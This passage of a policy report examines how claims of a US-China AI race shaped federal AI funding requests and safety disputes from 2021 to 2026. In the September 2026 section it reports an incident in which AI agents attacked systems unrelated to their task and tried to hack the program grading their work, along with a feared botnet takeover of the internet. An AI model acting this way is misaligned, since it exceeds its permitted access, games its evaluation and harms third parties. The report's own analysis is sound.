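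The order of events doesn't always support Leach's interpretation of such echoes as evidence that industry shapes what senators believe. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle, but the Nvidia executive whom Leach quotes using the same metaphor didn't testify until the third. Senator Chris Coons spoke at the first hearing about AI that reinforces Chinese Communist Party values, long before Rijul Gupta, who runs an AI company, warned against China's approach to regulation at the fifth. Industry may have persuaded the senators elsewhere, in meetings or through the press, but these examples can't show it.

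Industry's share of the witnesses was also smaller than Leach suggests. Leach writes that ten of sixteen participants represented industry, but the study's own appendix lists 21 witnesses and puts eleven of them, about half, wholly or partly in the technology industry. The study is better evidence of what people in the room took for granted than of who first persuaded them.

Gupta told senators not to copy China because its government regulates AI too heavily. In 2025 Sacks complained that Biden had "hamstrung" American companies with his order without asking whether China would do the same. Speakers can argue against regulation by citing China either as a country that regulates too much or as a rival that will regulate less.

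### Who gains from repeating the argument

Companies that want government help have a reason to mention China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that it is "an open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to anything gets it done. According to Transformer, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, in support of every policy it proposed. These included looser copyright rules for training data, which have little to do with Chinese military power.

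Defense contractors can gain more directly. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has said that either America or its adversaries will "own AI", and his company won contracts worth up to $10 billion. These dates and sums show that both companies had a motive to give such warnings, but not that the warnings won the contracts, since both also had products that the Pentagon wanted.

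In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay calling for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and electric power to beat China. Soon afterward he launched a hedge fund, now reportedly worth over $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers. Critics can call this a conflict of interest, since the fund could profit from the spending he called for, but someone who believed the essay would also make these investments.

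Commissions can also have conflicts of interest, though these are less obvious. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and several other members came from industry. Members could make recommendations that would benefit their own companies, and the commission's report carried the authority of a public body. Commissioners who study a threat also have some reason to find it serious, because further reports would be hard to justify if they found little to worry about.

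Campaign groups repeat the argument to voters. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements about an AI race with China. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund called Leading the Future in 2025. The fund raised more than $100 million, and it opposes policies that it thinks would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

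The race argument could be true even when the people making it stand to gain from it. A chip company can be right that American research funding is flat. Transformer, though critical, accepts that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns", and Hurd and Kelly had no AI product to sell. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports and Nvidia wants looser ones, and both say that their policy would help America win. Both companies have something to gain, so their interests don't show which of them, if either, is right.

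Critics also have interests. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has also supported CSET and RAND, two institutions that helped shape Biden's China policy. The funder also once gave OpenAI $30 million. Dismissing every claim connected with this money would mean rejecting important evidence both for and against the race argument.

A speaker's vested interest matters most when outsiders can't check the claim, as with Altman's story of a Chinese AGI project, and much less when the speaker quotes a published text.

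### Correctives

Translation projects such as DigiChina's are the most direct remedy, and they can give both sides a shared text whose meaning they can at least debate. Matt Pottinger quoted Xi's 2025 Politburo remarks to argue for export controls, while *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, which criticizes the race argument, cites a CSET page on the same session.

But a translation helps only those who read it. The $150 billion error reached Congress even though DigiChina had translated the 2017 plan. Even careful readers have less to check Putin's remark against, because the Kremlin text that Russialist reposted doesn't include it. A full translation of the lesson, alongside the Russian, would have saved several writers from mistakes.

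Scholars have also criticized the idea of a race itself. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews how writers justify the Cold War comparison and how others can challenge it. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (June 2026) collects essays against treating AI as a contest that one superpower must win and the other lose. Such work may persuade people who read it, but it is unlikely to reach those who know the idea of a race only from headlines.

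A 2026 House proposal calls for an official assessment of Chinese AI. From it, committees could learn how many chips China has, how good its models are and what its government is paying for, none of which they can learn from a quotation. Hurd and Kelly relied on companies for such facts in 2018, and members would have less need to do so if they had an assessment.

People would also quote an assessment, and an official summary can alter the original, as the Justice Department's version of China's 2030 goal did. An assessment would be harder to misuse if it printed the original Chinese beside each translation and separated what Chinese officials had said from what American analysts inferred. Committees could already ask witnesses who quote a foreign leader in written testimony to attach the full passage and its source.

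## What spending has been sought with these quotations?

Since 2021, American commissions, companies and officials have often warned about China when seeking federal help for AI, but they have seldom quoted a Chinese leader. Of five prominent requests and plans, only the one from Alexandr Wang of Scale AI clearly relied on Xi's own words. The others cited the 2017 plan, asserted a Chinese intention without giving a source, or simply declared that there was a race.

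### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018. Its 15 members, led by Eric Schmidt and former deputy defense secretary Robert Work, published their final report in March 2021. They wanted the government to double non-defense spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Peterson (2021), in *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative*, reported that they also wanted the Pentagon's annual AI research budget to rise from about $1.5 billion to $8 billion by 2025. Schmidt and Work, in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, called the combined $40 billion "a modest down payment". They asked for perhaps $35 billion more to revive American chip manufacturing, and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending in the coming years.

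The commissioners used Chinese evidence unevenly. In the executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report*, they wrote, "We know China is determined to surpass us in AI leadership," without citing a source. Two months earlier, in the introduction to NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), they had made the more modest claim that China had set goals and timelines "to lead the world in AI by 2030", citing DigiChina's translation of the 2017 plan in a footnote. They also quoted unnamed Chinese military leaders, from a magazine article, on using AI for "coordinated firepower strikes". The footnote is a fair use of the plan, but the sentence in the summary attributes to China an intention that goes beyond it.

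NSCAI noted that Congress had already adopted a number of its recommendations in the defense act for fiscal 2021. The commission also wanted civilian funding for AI research to double every year. The National AI Initiative Act, which Congress enacted two months before the commission's final report, called for a little over $1 billion for three civilian agencies in fiscal 2021. The largest share was for the National Science Foundation, whose AI budget was to grow by only 22% over four years, from $868 million to $1.06 billion by 2025.

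The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI for fiscal 2024, according to Transformer, less than a quarter of the commission's target for the following year. Transformer puts the 2021 figure at roughly $800 million, while Peterson gives $1.5 billion for defense AI research at about the same time. Military AI funding either more than doubled or grew by a fifth, depending on the starting figure.

The request for chip funding was much more successful. In 2022 Congress provided about $39 billion in subsidies for chip manufacturing, and Schmidt called the law a good start but "just the beginning", according to Roll Call. Schmidt and Work had argued for this money mostly from facts about supply, which members of Congress could check without knowing what any Chinese leader wanted. A single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips, and a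 recent shortage had cost one American carmaker an estimated $2.5 billion.

### Wang's claim that China spends three times as much

On July 18, 2023, Wang told a House Armed Services subcommittee that the Chinese were "on track to spend roughly three times the U.S. Government on AI". In the hearing transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2024), he does not specify who in China was spending the money. Time dropped the word "Government" and reported that China was spending three times more than "the U.S." Fox News reported that the Chinese government was spending three times as much as the American government.

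By December, Wang was also attributing the money to China's government. Wang (2023) told a Senate forum in *Written Statement* that the government was on track to spend $14.75 billion in 2023, compared with the $5.5 billion President Biden had requested for AI in fiscal 2024. The Chinese figure is about 2.7 times the American one.

The Chinese figure almost certainly covers all spending in China's AI market, not just government spending. It is identical to a forecast of that total for 2023 by IDC, a market research firm. CGTN, China's state broadcaster, had reported the forecast in *China's AI market spending to cover 10% of world total in 2023* (2023), three months before the hearing. The $5.5 billion American figure covered only federal money, so it excluded purchases such as a bank buying an AI system to answer its customers, which the $14.75 billion Chinese figure included.

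Comparing the same kind of spending in both countries gives the opposite result. IDC's *Worldwide Spending on AI-Centric Systems Forecast to Reach $154 Billion in 2023* (2023) put American spending at more than half of that total, or at least $77 billion, which is more than five times the Chinese figure. IDC ranked China third, behind the United States and Western Europe, and expected the Chinese market to grow the most slowly.

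Wang may still have been right that China's government spent more on AI than America's did, as Recorded Future later concluded for early 2025. But a market forecast cannot show this, and neither the subcommittee nor readers of the news reports could have known that he was comparing a whole market with a government budget.

Another ratio at the hearing has a similar problem. Representative Ro Khanna, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said that the share of its military budget China was spending on AI was almost ten times the United States' share. Wang repeated this in December and cited a CSET study of Chinese military contracts. However, CSET concluded that the two militaries invested roughly the same amount in AI, and it could estimate only a minimum for China, $1.6 billion a year. With equal spending, China's share would be ten times as large only if its military budget were a tenth of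 America's. Its official budget in 2020 was about a quarter of America's, which implies a fourfold difference. China's actual AI spending may be higher, but the study does not establish a tenfold difference.

Wang quoted Xi as saying that China must march "in the front ranks" of AI theory and "occupy the high ground" in core technologies. He dated the remark to 2019, though it appears to come from the Politburo session of October 2018. His written statement in December had more serious errors. He said that Xi had called for "historic investment into AI", with a footnote to a translation whose title refers to "healthy development". He then said that Xi had "since" described AI as a potential "leapfrog development" for national security, but cited the 2017 plan, an earlier document from the State Council. He also said that Xi had made AI leadership a core part of Made in China 2025, an industrial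 policy from 2015. AI is not among the ten priority sectors that USCC lists for that policy, though "new generation information technology" is.

Wang asked for much less than the commission did. In December he requested $500 million to prepare federal data for AI, $100 million to test AI systems, and $200 million to put AI into use within each of the military services. Scale sells data preparation and testing, so it stood to gain from much of this spending. But Wang also proposed a safety measure, asking Congress to require testing before the military deploys an AI system, with stricter tests for riskier uses. It is hard to tie any later appropriation to his testimony.

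### The proposed AGI program

In November 2024 the USCC asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, but did not specify an amount. It recommended authority for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and funding for them. It also wanted the defense secretary to give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in the government's system for defense orders, which requires suppliers to fill those orders before others.

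The commissioners defined AGI loosely, first as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, and then as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second definition is close to superintelligence, and a program to reach it could cost far more.

The commissioners did quote Chinese leaders elsewhere in the same chapter. In a 2021 speech, Xi told scientists to "resolutely win the battle over key core technologies", and in 2023 the State Council cited foreign "containment" as a reason to speed up scientific self-reliance. Both statements concern dependence on foreign technology, whereas the commissioners wanted Congress to fund AGI. Their prediction that whichever country leads in key technologies will "tip the balance of power in its favor" is close to Putin's 2017 remark, but they did not quote him.

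The commission can only advise, and Congress did not create the program in the following year.

### OpenAI, the AI Action Plan and the Pentagon

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan. OpenAI wrote that the right policies could ensure that democratic, American-led AI would "prevail over CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI". It also described the Chinese Communist Party as determined to overtake the United States by 2030. The goal in the 2017 plan names no rival, and OpenAI added one, as Mahmood had. OpenAI wanted faster construction of data centers, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. These measures would have been worth a great deal to the company, but mostly through permits, government purchases and legal changes rather than a single appropriation.

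The Action Plan, which the White House released in July, opens with the statement that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. In it, the administration promised to remove regulatory barriers, speed up AI infrastructure projects, discourage state AI rules and have the government, especially the Pentagon, buy AI faster. Two of these aims match OpenAI's proposals, but this doesn't prove that OpenAI persuaded the administration. Trump had revoked Biden's AI order in January, before OpenAI made its submission, and other companies wanted similar things. Personal connections may have mattered more than any document. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had been a managing director at Scale AI, according to Transformer.

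The Action Plan could not appropriate money. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI Acceleration Strategy for the military, under which moving too slowly is considered riskier than moving imperfectly. According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, "the budget did not follow". That is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's $55 billion request for its drone group for fiscal 2027, unless the quotation refers to money that Congress had already provided. The request is far larger than the $8 billion a year that NSCAI sought for defense AI research, but the two are not directly comparable because drones also need airframes, engines and weapons.

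### How much work the quotations do

| Request or plan | Use of Chinese statements | What its authors sought | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI, 2021 | Cited the 2017 plan in a draft; asserted an intention in the final summary | $40 billion a year for research by the mid-2020s; perhaps $35 billion for chips | Large chip subsidies; much smaller increases for research |
| Wang, 2023 | Quoted Xi | $500 million for data, plus money for testing and military use | No clear link to an appropriation |
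| USCC, 2024 | Cited no Chinese statement about AGI | An AGI program, with no sum | No such program in the following year |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Asserted an intention and named China throughout | Data centers, government purchasing, looser copyright rules | The Action Plan adopted the first two aims |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Declared a race | Faster permits and purchasing, fewer rules | Executive policy; new money needs Congress |

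The Chinese statements that Wang and NSCAI used were helpful to their arguments but not essential. Without Xi's words, Wang would still have had the spending comparison, China's drone swarms and its 79 large language models. NSCAI would have lost a little more without the 2017 plan, which supported its claim that China had a timetable. But the commission also relied on an index of countries' AI capacity, research on where scientists choose to work, and America's dependence on foreign chips.

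Other speakers at Wang's hearing made their case without quoting an adversary. Representative Mike Gallagher, the chairman, was convinced that the Chinese Communist Party would "likely use that technology for evil" if it won, but cited no Chinese source. Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute said that large language models might be moving the competition back in America's favor. He thought this was a reason to be "aggressive and deliberate", so speakers could argue for acceleration whether they thought China was ahead or behind.

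### Did the quotations move money?

Wang's testimony and the release of ChatGPT both came too late to influence the record $1.8 billion request for fiscal 2024. Wang told the Senate forum that the military budget process begins roughly 18 months before the president releases a request, typically in February. Work on the fiscal 2024 request therefore began around August 2021, five months after NSCAI's final report. Wang also said that the Pentagon had to settle its figures well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The commission could have influenced the request, and so could Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

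Some of the increase in civilian research spending was under way before the commission finished its work. Peterson reported that Congress let the National Science Foundation spend twice as much on AI in fiscal 2021 as it had in fiscal 2019. The commission may already have had some influence, because it had been issuing recommendations since 2019. Senator Chuck Schumer first discussed his bill for $100 billion in technology research at a conference the commission hosted that year.

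Warnings about China do not seem to reliably produce the amounts requested. By Wang's figures, Biden's whole AI request for fiscal 2024 was about a sixth of what NSCAI wanted for civilian research alone in fiscal 2026. But the commission's target lasted. Wang cited a news report in late 2023 that Schumer was seeking $32 billion for AI research, the sum NSCAI had named in 2021. A precise request from an official commission may be more useful to a senator than a quotation from Xi, because it can go straight into a bill.

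By then lawmakers had other reasons to spend, which did not depend on anything Chinese leaders had said about AI. Wang also told the senators about AI on the battlefield in Ukraine and complained that the Pentagon had no money set aside for large language models.

Most AI spending did not depend on Congress. IDC expected banks and retailers to be the largest buyers in 2023, and three of the leading uses were in sales and customer service. A bank buys a customer service system to save money or attract customers, and Xi's views have little effect on that decision. The largest American cloud companies plan to spend about twenty times as much in 2026 as NSCAI wanted per year for civilian research.

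Quotations could still have affected decisions in ways that don't show up in budget totals. A senator who already favors a program might use Xi's words to win over a doubtful colleague, or a warning about China might affect which of two programs gets the same money. A better test would compare similar requests made with and without such warnings. The record of these five suggests that the quotations helped people present their case, but gives little reason to think they caused much of the spending.

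### The case for spending anyway

The best argument for the military spending starts from what China's military was buying. CSET identified 343 contracts for AI-related equipment in 2020, mainly for analyzing intelligence, predicting when equipment would need maintenance, information warfare, and navigation and target recognition in autonomous vehicles. China's military was also investing in ways to jam and blind American sensors, and in undersea vehicles, where the United States has long had an advantage. The United States would need defenses against these systems regardless of what Xi had said about AI.

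CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* recommends that Washington invest in counter-sensing, deception and resilience in response to Chinese interest in AI surveillance, especially at sea and in space. It also recommends dialogue with China about AI systems that help commanders make decisions. Someone could support both recommendations without believing that China wants to rule the world.

Some needs would exist even without China. According to Wang, the director of the agency that analyzes satellite images estimated that it would need more than eight million analysts by 2027 to process them all. Schmidt and Work worried that only a few big companies and powerful states would be able to afford major breakthroughs, which is a reason to give universities public money for computing. NSCAI also wanted research on AI security and better testing, so part of the money it requested would have gone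 to safety.

This case is strongest for specific purchases that respond to a known capability, and weaker for very large sums or a crash program. AI accounted for only about 1.9% of the public PLA contracts in CSET's study. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reviewed 59 Chinese-language articles from 2020 to 2022 and found that many Chinese defense experts worried about being behind the American military. These experts may have been seeking bigger budgets themselves. Still, a Pentagon official who wants to know how much spending is enough would learn more from these contracts and the experts' concerns than from the 2030 goal.

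### A quotation used for export controls

In 2026 Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, quoted a Chinese source for a different purpose, to argue that China depends on American technology and that its companies will try to get around export controls. Quaggin reported in *China willing to ‘buy’ or ‘steal’ US tech to get ahead* that Moolenaar cited the founder of DeepSeek as saying that "our problem has never been funding. It's the embargo on high-end chips."

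The quotation supports its conclusion unusually well. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, was describing a problem at his own company, which he was well placed to understand. If DeepSeek's problem is a lack of chips, a policy that withholds chips affects it directly. By contrast, Xi's wish to "occupy the high ground" does not indicate whether Congress should buy datasets, fund universities or build data centers.

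Liang's remark does not settle the argument over export controls. He spoke for one company and had an interest in getting the embargo lifted, so he may have exaggerated the harm. He made the remark in a 2024 interview, and DeepSeek released its celebrated model in January 2025 despite the controls. Nvidia could also reply that the controls give Chinese companies a reason to develop their own chips.

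Liang's remark also weakens the case for judging the race by who spends more. If money was never DeepSeek's main problem, Congress would have learned little about how fast the company could advance even from an accurate version of Wang's comparison.

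## What has the argument done to proposed safety rules?

The race argument has had a more visible effect on safety measures than on budgets. In May 2026 Trump postponed an order on testing AI models, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. In September he gave much the same reason for rejecting a slowdown. One explanation is that funding needs majorities in both houses of Congress, while blocking a rule may only require persuading one person with the power to stop it. But the argument has also failed repeatedly. Congress has declined to block state AI laws despite warnings that they would benefit China, and California and New York have enacted safety laws.

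### The theory that rivalry leads to deregulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, details how talk of a race could weaken regulation. Abiri describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments give up safety oversight because they expect this to put them ahead in AI, and expect being ahead to make them secure. In this account, they believe each extra month of speed does more for national security than oversight could do by reducing risk. Vice President JD Vance made a similar argument in Paris in February 2025, warning that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry "just as it's taking off". In the same speech, he said that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and intelligence services.

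The belief is reasonable only if speed produces a lasting lead, if regulation slows companies considerably, and if the lead makes a country safer than the oversight would have. Abiri argues that none of these is true. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, which suggests that leads don't last. To dispute that regulation slows companies considerably, Abiri cites research on environmental rules, including a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. Abiri also argues that weaker oversight would make a country less safe, because it would help hostile states and small groups use AI for disinformation, hacking and biological weapons, and would remove the tools for keeping AGI under control. If every country reasons this way, all of them end up in more danger.

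Defenders of speed can use some of this to support their own case. If America's lead is only a few months, a rule that delays American developers by a few months could erase it. Environmental rules are also an imperfect comparison, because carmakers plan new models years ahead, while AI companies release them every few months. But Abiri also makes an empirical claim, that the Regulation Sacrifice has become "a dominant policy paradigm". Recent disputes over AI rules are a good test of that claim.

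### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to assess whether a model could cause catastrophic harm, take precautions against it, and keep the ability to shut the model down. The state's attorney general could have sued those who broke the rules.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to contact their assembly members about the bill SB 1047. According to Transformer, the site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the firm, had already written in an essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Neither warning included a quote from a Chinese official.

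The website's claim depends on testing being slow or expensive enough to matter. That was doubtful, because the largest American developers had promised at a summit in Seoul that May to write their own safety frameworks and test their models against them. Some opponents had more specific objections. People who release models for anyone to modify feared being held responsible for what others did with those models. OpenAI and several of California's Democrats in Congress thought the federal government should make such rules.

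California's legislature passed the bill despite the appeal to assembly members, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, Newsom complained that the bill singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how risky their use was, and could give the public a false sense of security. He did not mention China. He boasted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he was clearly thinking about the industry's success, but losing companies to other states would have been a more immediate worry for a governor than losing a race to Beijing. Newsom may have heard the China argument in private, but the public record gives little reason to think it was decisive.

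Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and protects employees who raise concerns. The law is weaker than SB 1047, mainly because it relies on disclosure. But it is still a safety law in the state where most of the leading American AI companies have their headquarters, and Newsom signed it when warnings about China were louder than in 2024.

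### Preemption of state laws

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. Supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Transformer quotes the head of the American Edge Project, a campaign group that Meta funds, as saying that a "patchwork" of state laws would "only slow American innovation and give China an opportunity to surge ahead".

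The argument is right that fifty different laws cost more to follow than one, and that small companies find the cost hardest to bear. But that would be true even if China had no AI industry, and the usual remedy is a single national standard. The House's moratorium would have stopped the states from acting and put no federal safety law in place of theirs. Governors and state attorneys general of both parties objected that this took away their powers, and others worried about losing state laws that protect children and artists.

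On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Even Cruz, its main supporter, voted for removal. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because a compromise had just collapsed and the measure was clearly going to lose. But it was still a heavy defeat for an argument that senators of both parties accept in general terms. Supporters then tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, where a national security argument should have been strongest, and failed again.

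Trump's executive order that December was only a partial substitute, because suing states and limiting their funds does not repeal their laws. Later that month, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The order may have discouraged other states from passing laws, but that would be hard to detect because legislators seldom announce that they dropped an idea for fear of a lawsuit.

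The White House went back to Congress in 2026 with a national policy framework. The framework would override state AI laws and create no new regulatory bodies, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. It was still a proposal in July.

State officials have also kept restricting data centers. ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) reports that state lawmakers are introducing restrictions at a record pace, although Trump has aimed his warnings about China largely at people who want to limit data centers or slow AI. In Pennsylvania, for example, developers who want state permits must make binding commitments on energy costs and the environment. These rules mostly concern electricity, water and noise, so they are not AI safety measures, but they suggest that warnings about China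 have limited influence on voters worried about their electricity bills.

### The order on reviewing frontier models

After a security scare, the federal government came the closest it had to a formal system for examining AI models before release. In April 2026, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street executives to an urgent meeting about the cybersecurity risks of Claude Mythos, a new Anthropic model (Binkley and O'Brien, *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, 2026). Banks and other institutions were worried about how good AI had become at finding weaknesses in software.

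The White House drafted an order in response, and *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked copy. Most of it concerned the government's own defenses, including stronger protection for federal networks, more cybersecurity hiring, and a clearinghouse at the Treasury for finding and repairing software flaws. One section dealt with frontier models, the most capable ones. A developer could ask the government whether a new model qualified as a "covered frontier model", under a threshold based on classified tests led by the National Security Agency. If it did, the developer could give the government and certain "trusted partners" access for up to 90 days before public release, so they could find and fix vulnerabilities first.

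The draft order made participation voluntary and stated that nothing in the section authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Several leading developers already let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, and the order would mostly have added coordination to that arrangement.

Trump was due to sign the order on May 21, with technology executives in attendance. The White House called off the signing about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," Trump told reporters, adding that he did not want to do anything to get in the way of that lead. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had phoned him that morning and reportedly passed on the industry's fear that voluntary reviews would become a licensing system,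 slow American developers and let China take the lead. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had also spoken with Trump since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*.

Sacks had some reason to fear licensing, since governments do sometimes make voluntary programs compulsory. But the last step of the argument, that licensing would give China the lead, is weak in this case. A company can train its next model while the government examines the current one, so a review before release delays sales much more than research. The National Security Agency would also have seen the model before anyone else outside the company. If the race is about national security, the agencies responsible for that security would have lost very little time.

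People also objected to the order for reasons unrelated to China. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported it but thought the 90-day period was a serious drawback, and they doubted that the testing center had enough staff. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months, so the government might have had six under review at once. Officials who chose the trusted partners could have favored some companies over others. A technology industry source asked Axios why the Treasury should lead on software vulnerabilities and whether companies could still share a model with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests.

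Another source told Axios that Trump delayed the order mainly because he "just hates regulation", and called the order "just something doomers wanted". If that is right, China was partly a respectable public reason for a decision Trump would have made anyway. He could have had both motives, and nobody outside the discussions can say how much each one mattered.

On June 2 Trump signed another version. According to Fortune's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) report, the order lets the government assess the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Trusted partners still get early access. The AP wrote that it was not immediately clear how much the order differed from the one Trump had declined to sign.

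The objection therefore delayed the order by twelve days but did not block it. It probably also weakened the order, because the review period fell by about two-thirds, as one would expect after complaints about speed. But concern about the testing center's workload could have led to the same cut, and a month may still be long enough to find the worst vulnerabilities.

Supporters of the order also talked about a race. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that Bessent belonged to the faction that wanted Trump to sign it. Three weeks after Trump signed, Bessent said that America's "biggest risk" in AI was China getting ahead (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Two days before the canceled ceremony, Vance had told reporters that Trump wanted both to win the race against all other countries and to protect people. Many officials evidently believe in the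 race and accept some testing, so the belief alone does not determine how they will act on a particular rule.

### The September 2026 debate on slowing down

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

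Amodei proposed three steps rather than a halt. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what others did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it. Musk and Sam Altman publicly agreed with Amodei.

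Trump answered the next day. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reported that he accepted the need for some regulation but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". He said the United States was leading China and added, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins."

The last phrase resembles Putin's 2017 remark, but Trump did not cite Putin or any Chinese leader. Trump's sentence is also vaguer, because Putin said what the leader in AI would get, while Trump did not say what winning AI means or what else the winner would gain. His sentence can't help anyone decide how much safety testing would be too much, because it implies that only the result of the race matters.

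Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, took a more moderate position. He wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that AI "doesn't run away", according to ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), a longer version of the same Associated Press report. But he also said that losing America's edge over China would threaten national security, and proposed a meeting with industry leaders. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, wanted "decisive action now" to slow development. Neither man gave details of what Congress should do.

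Sacks wrote in reply that if Amodei and the others thought AI was moving too fast, they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. This argument did not depend on China, and it was a fair challenge because these companies set the pace themselves. But a company that slows down alone loses customers to the others, and Amodei had written that some kinds of agreement between competitors were legally difficult and would need government support.

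Bessent said on September 8 that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins. Some accounts of the debate include this remark, but it came four days before Amodei's essay, so it was not a reply to it. After the essay, Bessent was more conciliatory. He told Axios that the United States was still the leader and was "open to discussions on avoiding shared risks", according to Curi and Caputo's *Scoop* (2026). *Scoop* also reports that the administration had flatly rejected calls for a slowdown because of the race with China. By October 3 Bessent was criticizing "alarmism" while conceding that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026).

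In the week after Amodei's essay, China's Foreign Ministry rejected the American companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering". Opponents of a slowdown could have quoted this as direct evidence for their view that American restraint would only let China catch up. It is much more relevant than the 2017 plan or anything Putin said, because it responds to the calls for a slowdown. It is still not conclusive, since a government that publicly refuses a proposal from foreign companies may privately accept a different one from a foreign government.

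The debate led to voluntary commitments. On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" that provides for internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

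Trump's position on China was less consistent than his slogan. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported his refusal at the start of October, shortly after Xi's visit to Washington. Yet the White House had used that visit to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei (2026) applauded in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In November, after meeting Xi again, Trump spoke of joint guardrails.

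Amodei's November essay also proposed a federal law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, admit embedded evaluators, and observe speed limits that prevent AI from improving itself without human control. In September, Congress was too divided to act, according to Garekar (2026) in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. Before the election, Jeffries called for a slower pace, so a bill is now more likely. But Trump could veto it, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him.

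### How well Abiri's theory fits

These disputes support a weaker version of Abiri's theory. The race argument seems to limit how ambitious federal safety measures are, but it has not stopped governments from adopting some. Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote after the canceled ceremony that voluntary measures had become the most Trump's policy on frontier models would include, rather than the minimum. The September accord fits that description. Trump was willing to sign commitments that companies could leave, even though several of their leaders had asked for something stronger.

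Trump's decision to revoke Biden's AI order on his first day in office fits Abiri's theory better than any of the later disputes do, because he removed existing oversight and promoted American leadership as the alternative. But he had campaigned against the order as a burden on innovation and free speech, so he would probably have revoked it even without Chinese competition.

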